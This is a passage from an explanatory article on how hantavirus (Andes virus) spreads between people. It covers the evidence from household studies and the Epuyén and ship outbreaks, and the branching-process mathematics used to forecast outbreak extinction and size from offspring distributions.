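| Definite person-to-person transmission: close contact with the patient, and a home in a city without rodent exposure | 3 |
| Probable: close contact with the patient and no major rodent exposure | 9 |
| Possible: the evidence did not favour either source | 2 |
| Almost certainly a shared rodent source | 2 |

The share of household contacts who caught the virus from the patient is 0.6% if only definite cases count and about 3% if probable and possible cases count too. The estimate varies fivefold even though the team found every case and tested every contact.

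Shared sources of infection also create false pairs of infector and infected. Two co-workers in Chile who had slept in the same room and demolished a rural storage shed fell ill six days apart. That is shorter than the known incubation period, so one could hardly have infected the other. Another two co-workers had also shared a room and demolished a shed, but they fell ill 27 days apart, and Ferrés and colleagues classed transmission between them as possible. Both men may instead have caught the infection from the same dust, and one may have had a longer incubation period.

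Cases from a gathering can be misleading in the same way. The ten people who caught the virus at the wake in Epuyén fell ill between about two weeks and 40 days later. The first and last fell ill more than three weeks apart, which is about the average gap between an infector and the person they infect. If a husband and wife had both caught the virus at the wake and he had fallen ill first, it would have looked from the dates as if he had infected her.

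Investigators can also mistake who infected whom. In four of the 14 Chilean households with more than one case, the first patient diagnosed was not the first to fall ill. Blood tests at enrolment found antibodies in six relatives or housemates who had been ill 14 to 20 days before the next person in the household. Five of the six had sought medical care, and two had been in hospital with a diagnosis of atypical pneumonia. Ferrés and colleagues then reclassified the earliest patient in each household as the first case. Without the blood tests, they would have attributed the infections to the wrong person. With COVID-19, investigators can make this mistake even when they have correct symptom dates, because patients often infect others before they feel ill, and the second person sometimes develops symptoms first.

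### Which exposure caused the infection

In the Chilean study's best-known result, Ferrés and colleagues found that 9 of 51 sexual partners fell ill (17.6%), compared with 5 of 423 other household contacts (1.2%). These figures exclude the two people who had almost certainly caught the virus from rodents.

Sexual partners also share beds, kiss, breathe the same air all night and nurse each other, so this doesn't show that sex transmits the virus. Among contacts who had shared the patient's bed, 12.7% fell ill, against 1.0% of the others. For deep kissing the figures were 12.7% and 0.7%. When the team put the exposures into one statistical model, the result depended on how the variables were chosen. One version kept only sexual partnership, and another also kept kissing, with an odds ratio for kissing of 5.0 and an interval from 0.9 to 28.5. With only 14 infected contacts, no method of choosing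 variables could separate the exposures much more reliably.

Suppose 20 people have each shared both a bedroom and a kitchen with a patient, and four of them catch the infection. The bedroom may carry a risk of 20% and the kitchen none, or the reverse, or each may carry about 10.6%. All three explanations fit the data equally well. To separate them, investigators need people who shared only the bedroom or only the kitchen, and families contain few such people. Lázaro, Cantoni and colleagues (2007) had the same problem in *Clusters of Hantavirus Infection, Southern Argentina*. They thought the virus might spread through both direct contact and airborne particles, but the relatives who infected each other had always been in direct contact.

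This became a public dispute in 2026. After the ship outbreak, many experts said that Andes virus spreads through "close and prolonged contact". Gounder, who acknowledged having used the phrase too, argued in *Can Andes virus spread through the air?* that it describes who is at most risk but not how the virus reaches them. A mourner at a wake, for instance, could catch the virus while talking with a sick person or just by spending hours in the same room. World Health Network, a campaign group, cited the Epuyén researchers' view that some transmission happened during ordinary social interaction. In *How Does Andes Hantavirus Spread Between People?* (2026), from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the virologist David Safronetz said that respiratory droplets were the likely route and that the virus spreads less efficiently than COVID-19.

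The evidence from the birthday party is mixed. Toledo and colleagues pointed out that the person sitting next to the first patient did not catch the virus, and neither did at least six others less than a metre away. Counting the two infected guests at his table, at least nine people were within a metre of him, and two of them fell ill. Of the roughly 90 guests farther away, three fell ill. The risk was therefore several times higher close to him, but three of the five infections happened farther away. Most close contacts of Andes virus patients escape infection, so the uninfected neighbours are a weak reason to doubt the whole reconstruction, as Toledo and colleagues did.

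The encounter near the restroom is the most disputed link. Goodman's article suggests that a few moments of contact may be enough for infection, but this guest was at the same party and may instead have caught the virus through the air of the room. Investigators who ask two people at the same party whether they met will often find that they did, but they have no comparable way to find out whether the two shared air, which guests would not remember. Deplatform Disease adds that the investigators collected these memories afterwards, so the two guests may have spent more time together than anyone recalled.

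People on the other side of the dispute cite the lack of infections among hospital workers. About 82 health workers at the regional hospital in Esquel were exposed to Epuyén patients with symptoms, and none caught the virus, although few of those working in intensive and emergency care wore protective equipment. But if each had faced the 1.2% risk of a Chilean household contact who was not a sexual partner, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance that none would be infected. The result rules out a risk as high as that of sexual partners but is only weak evidence against smaller risks.

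The hospital evidence may also reflect timing. In Epuyén, investigators traced 17 of the 33 transmissions to the first day of the infector's fever, and patients usually reach hospital later than that. Mass General Brigham's *Preparing for Andes Virus Outbreaks to Prevent Transmission* reports infected health workers elsewhere, in three of seven outbreaks, mostly where hospitals had taken no special precautions or the outbreak reports did not describe any. Goodman reports that two workers at the small hospital in Epuyén also fell ill, although Martínez and colleagues reported no transmission from patients to staff in either hospital. The two workers may have caught the virus in the village, outside work.

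Contact lists may omit exposures before the fever. In a reanalysis of contact records from Epuyén and from a 1996 outbreak in El Bolsón, described by Wu (2026), the epidemiologists Jason Andrews and Isaac Bogoch estimated that a quarter of transmission occurred before the onset of severe feverish illness. Ferrés and colleagues had found the virus's genetic material in patients' blood cells 5 to 15 days before symptoms, though this doesn't prove that the patients were infectious then. A tracer who starts the list on the day the fever begins will miss earlier transmission and may attribute it to a later contact.

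### Definitions that limit what investigators can find

Before tracers can list contacts, somebody has to define one. The definitions for Andes virus have varied widely.

| Setting | Who counted as a contact | Examples of people left out |
|---|---|---|
| Household study in Chile, 2001–2005 (Ferrés and colleagues) | Anyone aged two or over who slept in the patient's house for at least one night, from 30 days before the patient's symptoms to 7 days after they began | Colleagues, friends and party guests who lived elsewhere |
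| Hospital in Coyhaique, Chile, 1997 (Toledo and colleagues) | Staff who worked within two metres of a patient, handled patients' specimens or took part in an autopsy | Staff who shared a ward's air from farther away |
| Quarantine in Epuyén, from December 2018 (Deplatform Disease) | For the high-risk group, anyone with more than 30 minutes of close contact with a confirmed patient who had symptoms | The guest who met the first patient near the restroom |
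| WHO's criterion in 2026 (ASM) | Anyone within about two metres of a patient for at least 15 minutes | People who sat across the room for hours |

Even a well-run household study can't detect transmission at a wake. If tracers had applied the 30-minute rule at the birthday party, they would have left one of the five infected guests off the high-risk list. If that guest had then fallen ill, the tracers might have attributed the infection to a rodent or another patient.

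*Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections* shows how such results become general advice. The review describes a programme in the Los Ríos region of Chile that followed 106 close contacts between 2021 and 2025. Six caught the virus, all within households, and the review concludes that exposure at home is the main route. That may be true of Los Ríos, but if most of the close contacts lived with a patient, most of the infections the programme could find would be in households. In Epuyén, where investigators also looked at social events, 15 of the 33 secondary cases came from the party and the wake.

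Past outbreaks also influence who is counted as a contact. Investigators find transmission among the contacts they list, officials use those findings to define contacts in their guidance, and tracers in the next outbreak list the same kinds of contact. Learning whether other contacts cause infection requires following some people whom the definition excludes. European countries were still looking for a common approach in August 2026, when the European Commission asked how to classify contacts after an imported case. ECDC responded with *Rapid scientific advice on the management of contacts* (2026).

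### Measuring which contacts transmit

Researchers have tried to reduce the guesswork by surveying people about their contacts first and testing them for infection afterwards. Kucharski, Kwok and colleagues (2014), in *The contribution of social behaviour to the transmission of influenza A in a human population*, studied the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong. They asked people about their contacts, used antibody tests to find out who had been infected, and compared models in which age and reported contacts affected the risk of infection in different ways.

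A person's risk of infection depended strongly on the average number of contacts in their age group, and much less on the contacts they reported. This supports using surveys to predict which age groups an epidemic will hit, but surveys are less useful for identifying which of an individual's contacts are dangerous. A person's contacts on one day are a poor guide to their contacts over a whole epidemic, and a survey doesn't record which of the people they met were infectious.

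During the COVID-19 pandemic, the contact-tracing app in England and Wales used Bluetooth signals to estimate how close two phones were and for how long. If a user tested positive, the app could notify the people who had been nearby. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with the positive tests that notified people later reported.

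The probability of a reported infection at first rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour of exposure, and it kept rising over several days. Most exposures were short, with a median of 0.7 hours, but those that led to transmission had a median of 6 hours. Longer exposures at a greater distance carried a similar risk to shorter ones close by. Households accounted for about 6% of contacts but 40% of transmissions, so a household contact was roughly ten times as likely as any other to transmit the virus.

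The phone data are much better evidence than interviews because the phones recorded exposures before anyone knew who would fall ill, so memory could not bias the records. With 7 million contacts, the researchers could also compare many combinations of distance and duration, which a study with 14 infected contacts can't do.

A notified person may still have caught the virus from somebody else, which researchers can allow for on average but not in any one case. Bluetooth can't detect an open window or a mask. Duration may be a proxy for other kinds of contact, because people who spend two days near each other usually share meals and a bathroom. The data also cover only contacts whom the app notified, so they leave out exposures that its designers did not consider long and close enough.

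There is no reason to expect the figures to apply to another virus. Andes virus is rarer and less transmissible, and much of its transmission seems to occur around the day the fever begins, so when a contact happens may matter more than how long it lasts.

### Checking links against virus genomes

Comparing virus genomes can test a proposed link between two patients without relying on anyone's memory. A virus accumulates small copying errors as it spreads, so two patients in the same chain should carry nearly identical viruses. If their genomes differ a lot, the proposed link is wrong, but a match doesn't confirm it because many other links would also be possible.

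Matching genomes from Epuyén may prove little about who infected whom. Laboratories obtained complete or nearly complete genomes from 27 patients, and according to ESCV, 78% of them, or about 21, carried the same version of the virus. The genomes don't show who infected whom among those 21, so the links between them are based on interviews and dates. Five of the six other versions did not spread to another patient, so they provide no links between patients.

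ESCV's summary also says that the genomes confirm a single introduction from rodents. Toledo and colleagues disagree, because rodents in one area can carry the same variant, and several villagers might have caught it from them separately. They consider matching genomes strong evidence only when the patients probably caught the virus in different places. Across five studies of clusters, they found at most 12 cases that met this condition, up to six of them from Epuyén. In *Host–Virus Immune Interactions in Andes Virus Infection*, Alanazi, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that genetic similarity strengthens the case for a link that contact records already suggest, but can't show who infected whom or exclude a shared source.

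Still, rodents are unlikely to have infected a group of people who all attended the same party or wake. Together, the genomes, dates and gatherings make person-to-person spread in Epuyén very likely, even though few of the individual links are certain. A smaller Chilean outbreak in 2011 supports this. Martinez-Valdebenito, Palma and colleagues describe five cases. Two household contacts and two health workers fell ill after exposure to the first patient, and the virus sequences were consistent with spread from that patient.

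Genomes are most useful for showing who infected whom when the virus mutates at least once in a typical transmission. Andes virus mutates slowly. Safronetz's laboratory passed one human sample through hamsters 25 times and found a single mutation that changed a viral protein, ASM reports. The virus on the ship in 2026 still closely resembled the one from Epuyén. As a result, sequencing ten of the ship's 13 cases left some of the links between cases uncertain, according to Gavi's *Death on the high seas*. Even the COVID-19 virus, which acquires roughly two mutations a month, often passes from one person to another unchanged.

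### When the data are good enough

In a study of Andes virus in Chile, researchers could definitely link only 3 of 16 cases to a sick member of the household, even though they had planned the study in advance and visited households every week. The three patients lived in cities, where they had no exposure to rodents, which ruled out infection from that source. They had been in close contact with one sick member of the household, and they fell ill 16 to 23 days after that person, as expected for this virus.

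To learn which kinds of exposure cause infection, investigators need more than a few confirmed transmission links. They need to know everyone in the group, record exposures before infections appear, regularly test people who feel well, and have enough variety that some people had one kind of exposure without the others. If the pathogen mutates often, genetic differences between cases help rule out people who were not the source. Studies that observe households daily can come close to meeting these conditions, as can large datasets from contact-tracing apps when the disease is common.

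Early in an outbreak, investigators rarely have the information they need to tell which contacts cause infection. In Epuyén, the quarantine of contacts began about eight weeks after the party, when the 61-year-old guest and his wife had already infected 16 people. Investigators had to ask villagers about evenings that had seemed unimportant at the time, and 11 of the patients died. On the ship, the first patient fell ill on 3 April 2026, and WHO heard of the outbreak on 2 May. In both outbreaks, most of the exposures that caused infection were over before anyone had a reason to record them.

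## From an offspring distribution to a forecast

If investigators can settle who infected whom despite these difficulties, a forecaster can estimate R and k from the counts, as the next section describes, and then calculate how likely the outbreak is to die out and how large it may become. Forecasting when the cases will occur usually takes a computer simulation.

### Generating functions

The calculations are easier with the whole offspring distribution in one formula, which mathematicians call a *probability generating function*:

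G(s) = P(0) + P(1) s + P(2) s² + P(3) s³ + ...

P(j) is the probability that a patient causes j secondary cases, and s is any number from 0 to 1. For the ten patients in the first section, G(s) = 0.7 + 0.1s + 0.1s² + 0.1s⁷.

Suppose each secondary case independently has a probability s of recovering without hospital treatment. G(s) is then the probability that none of a patient's secondary cases needs hospital treatment. If a patient infected two people, the probability that neither needs it is s², and for seven people it is s⁷. If the patient infected nobody, it is 1. G(s) is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each number of secondary cases is. With the ten patients' distribution and s = 0.5, G(s) is 78%.

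For the negative binomial distribution, the long sum shrinks to

G(s) = (1 + R(1 − s)/k)^(−k)

and for the Poisson distribution it becomes e^(−R(1−s)). Setting s = 0 leaves only P(0), the probability that a patient infects nobody.

### The chance that a chain dies out

Let q be the extinction probability of a chain that starts with one patient. The chain dies out only if the chains that descend from each of that patient's secondary cases all die out. Each of those has the same probability q, because the model gives every patient the same offspring distribution. The probability that all of them die out is therefore G(q), and so

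q = G(q)

The equation always has the solution q = 1, but if R is above 1 it also has a smaller one. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, finds the extinction probability by counting generations, with the first patient as generation 0. The probability that generation 1 is empty is G(0). The probability that generation 2 is empty is G(G(0)), and each further generation needs one more application of G. These probabilities rise towards q but never pass the smaller solution, because G maps any number below that solution to another number below it. The extinction probability is therefore the smallest solution between 0 and 1. If R is 1 or less and some patients infect nobody, the only solution is 1 and every chain ends.

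For R = 2 and k = 1, the equation is q = 1/(1 + 2(1 − q)), which rearranges to 2q² − 3q + 1 = 0. Its solutions are 1/2 and 1, so half of all introductions die out. For most other values of k there is no neat solution, but applying G a few dozen times, starting from zero, gives a close approximation.

| Offspring distribution, R = 2 | First patient infects nobody | Generation 3 is empty | Chain eventually dies out (q) | Average cases in generation 5, if there are any |
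|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 19% | 20% | 40 |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 33% | 47% | 50% | 63 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 74% | 86% | 89% | 274 |

With k = 0.1, about 74% of patients infect nobody, so most of the 89% of chains that die out end with the first case.

In all three rows, generation 5 has 2⁵ = 32 cases on average, counting chains that have already ended. Miller points out that a response scaled to that average will nearly always be the wrong size. It is wasted on chains that have ended and too small for those that continue, especially when k is small.

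A disease with a lower R can be more likely to take hold than one with a higher R. A single introduced case has a 58% chance of starting a lasting epidemic if R = 1.5 and the offspring distribution is Poisson, but only a 16% chance if R = 3 and k = 0.1.

With the R0 and k used in the Andes virus simulations described earlier, the formula gives a q of 71%. This agrees with the simulations, in which over 70% of outbreaks had died out within four months.

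### Several introductions

If several people bring the infection into a population separately, the outbreak dies out only if every chain does, which has probability q^m for m independent introductions. With R = 2 and Poisson offspring, two introductions both die out only 4% of the time. With the same R and k = 0.1, all chains die out 79% of the time for two introductions, 56% for five and 10% for twenty. Six introductions give roughly even odds that at least one will take hold. A disease with a very small k may therefore fail to spread in many cities and still be almost certain to spread somewhere.

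The same rule can update a forecast with new information. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, a chain starting from one patient has an 89% chance of dying out. If investigators learn that this patient infected seven people, none of whom has infected anyone yet, the chance falls to 0.89⁷, or about 44%. If six of the seven then recover without infecting anyone, and the seventh is only just becoming infectious, the chance returns to 89%.

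### The distribution of outbreak sizes

Forecasters may also want to know how many people a chain will infect before it ends. Let N be the total number of cases, including the first patient. Then

P(N = n) = (1/n) × P(n patients have n − 1 secondary cases in all)

The total has to be n − 1 because everyone in the chain except the first patient is somebody's secondary case. The factor 1/n is needed because most orderings of the counts describe impossible chains. Suppose n = 3 and we list the patients in order of infection. The counts 2, 0, 0 describe a patient who infected two people, neither of whom infected anyone. The orders 0, 2, 0 and 0, 0, 2 are impossible, because if the first patient infected nobody, there is no second patient.

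We can produce n orderings of any list by repeatedly moving its first count to the end. All n are equally likely because the patients' counts are independent. Exactly one describes a complete chain, which we can show by keeping a tally of patients whose secondary cases we have not yet counted. The tally starts at 1. Each patient we deal with lowers it by one and raises it by that patient's number of secondary cases, and the chain ends when it reaches zero. Going through the whole list lowers the tally by exactly one. If we write the counts in a circle, the only starting point that keeps the tally above zero until the last patient is just after the place where the tally first reached its lowest value.

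If each patient's count follows a negative binomial distribution, the total for n patients does too, with mean nR and dispersion parameter nk. Substituting this into the formula gives

P(N = n) = Γ(nk + n − 1) / (Γ(nk) n!) × (k/(k + R))^(nk) × (R/(k + R))^(n−1)

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, used this distribution to estimate R and k from the sizes of past outbreaks. A forecast instead uses values of R and k to calculate the probabilities of different outbreak sizes.

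| Offspring distribution, R = 2 | 1 case | 2–10 cases | More than 10, then ends | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.05% | 79.7% |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 0.8% | 50.0% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 73.8% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 11.0% |

An outbreak that reaches 11 cases has therefore passed the stage when it was most likely to die out. The chance that it will end by itself is less than 0.1% with a Poisson offspring distribution, 1.6% with k = 1 and 21% with k = 0.1.

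If R is below 1, every chain ends, and the average size is 1/(1 − R). Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated an R of 0.30 for monkeypox in the 1980s, which implies an average of 1.4 cases per introduction. A free software package from EpiForeSITE, a project with funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calculates the probabilities of different outbreak sizes and durations from R, k and the number of people infected at the start.

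### Adding time

None of these formulas contains a date. With a generation interval of three days, generation 5 occurs about two weeks after the first infection, but for Andes virus, with an interval of about 23 days, it occurs after nearly four months. Simulation is the usual way to add dates. Funk and Azam, in *Theoretical background for epichains*, describe the method behind one widely available program, which dates each case as it simulates the branching process:

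1. Start with one case and a date, and draw its number of secondary cases.
2. For each secondary case, draw a generation interval and add it to the infector's date.
3. Repeat for every new case until no cases are left, the dates pass the end of the forecast, or the outbreak exceeds a chosen size.
4. Run the whole simulation thousands of times and count how often each result occurs.

The size limit is necessary because, if R is above 1, some simulated outbreaks would never stop. Funk and Azam treat any chain that passes the limit as infinite. The table above shows that this causes little error if the limit is high enough, since large outbreaks rarely die out by chance.

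Generation intervals need as much care as offspring counts. Kollepara, Poletto and Miller (2026) explain in *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* that intervals measured by tracing new cases back to their infectors are too short while an outbreak is growing. Recent cases outnumber earlier ones, so a new case is more likely to have caught the infection from someone infected recently. In the simplest epidemic model, the average observed interval early on is the true average divided by R0, so with an R0 of 2 it is half the true length. A forecaster who used uncorrected intervals would predict the right number of cases in each generation but expect them much too soon.

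### Keeping only the simulations that match

Officials usually ask about an outbreak they already know of, but a simulation that starts from one new case forecasts a new introduction. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, 89% of introductions die out, compared with only 21% of outbreaks that have already reached 11 cases. Outbreaks that never got past the first patient mostly go unnoticed, so they don't belong in the forecast.

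Simulation makes it easy to base a forecast on the cases seen so far. Suppose officials know of eight cases on day 60. The forecaster runs 100,000 simulations, keeps those with exactly eight cases by day 60, and uses what happens next in them as the forecast. The simulations can also be required to match other information, such as the date of the latest case or the size of the largest cluster. Fewer simulations match as more details are added, so forecasters often accept a range, such as seven to nine cases. A wider range keeps more simulations, including some that are unlike the real outbreak.

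The forecaster must also simulate how officials detect cases. If they find only half of all cases, the program should hide a random half of the simulated cases and compare the rest with the eight reported. Otherwise it will keep outbreaks of eight cases when it should mostly keep outbreaks of about sixteen.

If the forecaster is unsure of R and k, each simulation can use different values drawn from a plausible range. Matching then changes this range. If the outbreak has grown quickly, the remaining simulations will mostly have a high R or a small k, because such simulations can grow quickly from a single case.

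### Control measures as removed transmission

A control measure changes the forecast by preventing some transmissions. If R = 2, preventing more than half of them brings R below 1, and the outbreak will end. The threshold is two-thirds for R = 3, and 1 − 1/R in general.

It also matters which transmissions the measure removes. If it blocks every possible transmission with the same probability c, as masks might, the offspring distribution is still negative binomial, with the same k and a mean of R(1 − c). If health workers instead isolate a random share c of patients before they can infect anyone, the mean is the same but more patients infect nobody, and the generating function becomes c + (1 − c)G(s). For R = 3 and c = 0.5, the chance that an introduction starts a lasting epidemic is as follows.

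| Offspring distribution, R = 3 | No control | Everyone's transmission halved | Half of patients fully isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 94% | 58% | 29% |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 16% | 7% | 3% |

In every row, the chance that remains after isolation is half the chance that remains after the general reduction. The equation for q gives a similar rule for any c. For example, isolating a fifth of patients leaves four-fifths of the chance that remains after cutting everyone's transmission by a fifth.

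Preventing a secondary case has the same effect on the rest of a chain as letting it happen and then isolating that person before they infect anyone. The two policies therefore differ only in their effect on people already infected when control begins. Isolation stops half of those people from infecting anyone, while a general reduction leaves each of them with some chance of starting a chain. This gives isolation an advantage when an outbreak has one or two patients, but the advantage is smaller when there are hundreds, because some chain will probably survive under either policy unless R falls below 1.

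Real isolation also starts late. A simulation that tracks dates can represent this by deleting only the transmissions that happen after a patient enters isolation. In the Epuyén outbreak of Andes virus, about half of the transmissions happened on the first day of the infector's fever, so isolating every patient from the second day could have prevented at most half of them.

Other measures mainly remove the largest clusters. If a ban on gatherings had kept each of the ten patients in the first section from infecting more than two people, the patient who infected seven would have infected two, and the other nine would have infected as many as they did. R would have fallen from 1 to 0.5.

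### Uncertainty that remains when R and k are known

A forecast can be uncertain because the forecaster doesn't know R and k, or because who infects whom depends largely on chance. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and argue that most forecasts include only the first.

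Chance has a large effect even without superspreading. With R = 2 and Poisson offspring, generation 5 has 32 cases on average and a standard deviation of 31. With k = 0.1, the standard deviation is 144. Penn and colleagues attribute this spread to variation accumulating over generations. If the first patient happens to infect four people instead of two, every later generation will be about twice as large as expected, and each generation adds its own variation. In their simulation of an epidemic with Poisson offspring and an infection rate that rose and fell over time, the second wave was smaller than the first on average but more uncertain, because uncertainty from the first wave carried over.

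They also reanalysed the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong. Using the upper end of their estimates for the infection rate, they found that the epidemic could have died out early or grown to more than six times its actual size. For the COVID-19 epidemic in the United Kingdom, they used only information available by 16 March 2020, including an R0 between 2 and 4, and found that deaths by that date could have been more than four times as high.

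These multiples combine chance with pessimistic values for the infection rate, so they overstate the effect of chance by itself. A forecast for Hong Kong starting on day 60 gives a more direct comparison, with a full range 1.3 times as wide as the range due to uncertain parameters alone. The correction for chance is worthwhile but smaller than the paper's language suggests.

The difference is partly due to timing, because chance averages out as the number of patients grows. If R = 2 and the outbreak starts with 100 independent patients instead of one, the standard deviation in generation 5 falls from 98% of the mean to 10% with Poisson offspring, and from 451% to 45% with k = 0.1. Chance therefore matters most in the first weeks, when forecasters are most likely to rely on offspring counts, and its effect lasts longer when transmission is uneven. Penn and colleagues add that chance stays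 important when R is close to 1, as it often is once people respond to an epidemic.

### Errors in the offspring distribution

Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, measured how much errors in the offspring distribution affect the forecast. They changed each probability in a negative binomial distribution by a small random proportion, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and recalculated the extinction probability. They did this 1,000 times for each of many combinations of R0 (from 0.8 to 4) and k (from 0.01 to 10).

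Boudreau and colleagues found that the forecast is most sensitive near R0 = 1, where lasting epidemics first become possible, only if k is above about 0.3. When k is lower, meaning transmission is more uneven, the forecast is most sensitive at higher values of R0. Forecasters had generally expected the greatest sensitivity near R0 = 1.

Similarly, a small error in R near the threshold changes the estimated chance of a lasting epidemic by many more percentage points with Poisson offspring than with k = 0.1. When R rises from 1.1 to 1.2, the chance rises from 18% to 31% with Poisson offspring, but only from 1.7% to 3.2% with k = 0.1.

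A forecast's uncertainty depends on both its sensitivity to errors in R0 and k and the size of those errors. On the study's sensitivity scale, which ran from 0 to 0.78, the 2009 influenza pandemic in Italy scored 0.52 to 0.54 and early COVID-19 in China only 0.08 to 0.28. But researchers had estimated the influenza parameters very precisely, with an R0 of 1.30 to 1.34 and a k of 5.2 to 11.8. Across those ranges, the chance that one introduction starts an epidemic varies only from 36% to 43%. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* gave a range for k of 0.05 to 0.2 with R0 fixed at 2.5. The chance of an epidemic then varies from 7% to 24%, a wider range than for influenza despite the lower sensitivity.

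The study also used random, independent errors, but errors in real offspring counts are often biased in the same direction. If tracers miss links, for example, they record too many zeros and too few large counts. The method could incorporate such errors, but Boudreau and colleagues didn't test them, so we can learn little from their results about how far poor contact tracing would distort a forecast.

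### When susceptible people run out

A branching process assumes an endless supply of susceptible people, so its prediction that an outbreak "never ends" means only that the outbreak will grow until something outside the model stops it. *Heterogeneity matters* lists this assumption as a main weakness of the method, along with the difficulty of modelling control measures and geographical spread.

The problem appears early in a small population. Miller compared the formulas with simulated epidemics in populations of 100 and 1,000. With R0 = 2 and each patient infecting either nobody or three people, the results for the population of 100 differed visibly from the formula by generation 3, because some transmissions reached people who had already caught the infection. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith may have seen the same effect in monkeypox. Their models predicted more long chains than investigators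 had observed, and they suggested that patients were running out of susceptible people in their own households, though they lacked the data to be sure.

Researchers disagree about whether the offspring distribution can also predict how much of a population an epidemic will eventually infect. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick's classic answer, from the 1920s, depends only on R0. If everyone is equally susceptible and people mix at random, the infected share z solves z = 1 − e^(−R0 z), which gives about 80% for R0 = 2. This matches Miller's simulations, in which changing the offspring distribution changed how often an epidemic took hold but not how many people it infected when it did.

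Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues argue that the final share of the population infected depends on the whole distribution of secondary cases. They treat each patient's number of secondary cases as a sign of how many contacts that person has. Under this assumption, people with many contacts are more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it on, and most other people have so few contacts that the epidemic never reaches them. For R0 = 2 and k = 0.1, their formula gives a final share of at most 13%.

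They compared both approaches with reported infection rates for MERS, SARS, smallpox, COVID-19 and two influenza epidemics. The classic formula consistently predicted too many infections, and theirs came closer. The test is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge, because the infection rates, R0 and k often came from different populations, and control measures would have lowered the real numbers in any case. The two COVID-19 figures, 14% in a German municipality and 15.4% among women giving birth at two hospitals, date from 2020, when the virus was still spreading, so matching them doesn't show that the formula can predict the final share of people infected.

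The accuracy of the classic formula depends on whether superspreaders have more contacts or shed more virus, which offspring counts alone can't show. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* gives the recent mpox outbreak as an example of superspreading through more contacts. The formula would be more accurate if superspreaders shed more virus. Forecasters can avoid the question by using the branching process only for the early weeks, when the predictions are the same in both cases.

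### When people respond or share the same risks

The basic model also keeps R and k constant, as if nobody reacted to the outbreak. In Epuyén, R fell from above 2 to just below 1 once control measures began. A forecast made before those measures would have given the outbreak a good chance of growing indefinitely, while one using the later value would have predicted with certainty that it would end. Forecasters can simulate a change in R on a given date, as Penn and colleagues do with their time-varying infection rate, but they can't learn from the early offspring counts when R will change or by how much.

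Every formula in this section also assumes that patients infect others independently. Suppose seven people have just caught an infection in the same village. If each of their chains has a 90% chance of dying out, the rule for several introductions gives a probability of 0.9⁷, or 48%, that all seven die out. But suppose the 90% is an average over two equally likely possibilities. Either the local clinic isolates patients well and every chain dies out, or it doesn't and each chain has an 80% chance of dying out. The probability that all seven die out is then half of 100% plus half of 0.8⁷, which is 60%. If the outbreak survives, the clinic probably isolates patients badly, so the outbreak will also grow faster than the original forecast implied.

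Patients in the same outbreak often share a hospital, a household or a set of customs, and people copy one another's behaviour. Penn and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is unlikely to be completely valid, but keep it because the mathematics would be intractable without it. Modelling one common form of dependence, in which people tend to pass on the infection in the setting where they caught it, requires a multi-type branching process.

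## Estimating the offspring distribution from a few cases

A forecaster needs values for R and k to calculate an extinction probability, but early in an outbreak the only evidence may be ten or twenty offspring counts. Suppose for now that investigators know every link between the cases. The counts still give only a rough estimate of R and a much rougher one of k, and several biases remain.

### Fitting the ten patients

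The ten patients from the first section infected 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 people. The *likelihood* of a pair of values for R and k is the probability that ten patients with that offspring distribution would produce exactly these counts. The model treats patients as independent, so we multiply the probabilities of their separate counts:

L(R, k) = P(0)^7 × P(1) × P(2) × P(7)

Each P(j) comes from the negative binomial formula. With R = 1 and k = 0.2, the four probabilities are 0.699, 0.116, 0.058 and 0.0089, and the likelihood is about 5 in a million. Any exact list of counts is improbable, so a likelihood is useful only when compared with others. A Poisson distribution with the same mean has a likelihood about 1,100 times smaller.

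The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the pair of R and k values with the highest likelihood. The estimate of R is always the average count, here 1. No simple formula gives k, but a computer search finds 0.20. A quicker method sets the model's variance, 1 + 1/k, equal to the variance of the counts. That variance is 4.9 if we divide by nine, the usual adjustment for a small sample (the 4.4 in the first section came from dividing by ten), which gives a k of 0.26. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues describe a third method for surveillance reports that give only the average and the share of patients who infected nobody. It sets that share, here 0.7, equal to (1 + 1/k)^(−k), which gives 0.20 again.

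The gap between 0.20 and 0.26 is trivial compared with the range of values that fit the counts reasonably well.

| k | Likelihood of the ten counts, relative to the best k | Chance that one introduction starts a lasting epidemic, if R were 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Poisson (no limit on k) | 0.001 | 80% |

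A standard 95% interval includes every k whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum. Here it runs from 0.03 to 1.2. Even if R were known to be 2, the chance of a lasting epidemic would range from 4% to 53% across this interval.

R is uncertain too, with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.7. Both estimates depend heavily on one patient, who infected seven people. The other nine patients caused three secondary cases, so excluding that patient lowers the estimate of R to 0.33. Matching variances then gives a k of 0.67 instead of 0.26, and a Poisson distribution fits almost as well as a negative binomial.

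### Why k is so hard to estimate

Most of the information about k comes from the rare large counts, and a small sample often has none. Without them, transmission looks more even than it is, so estimates of k from small samples tend to be too high.

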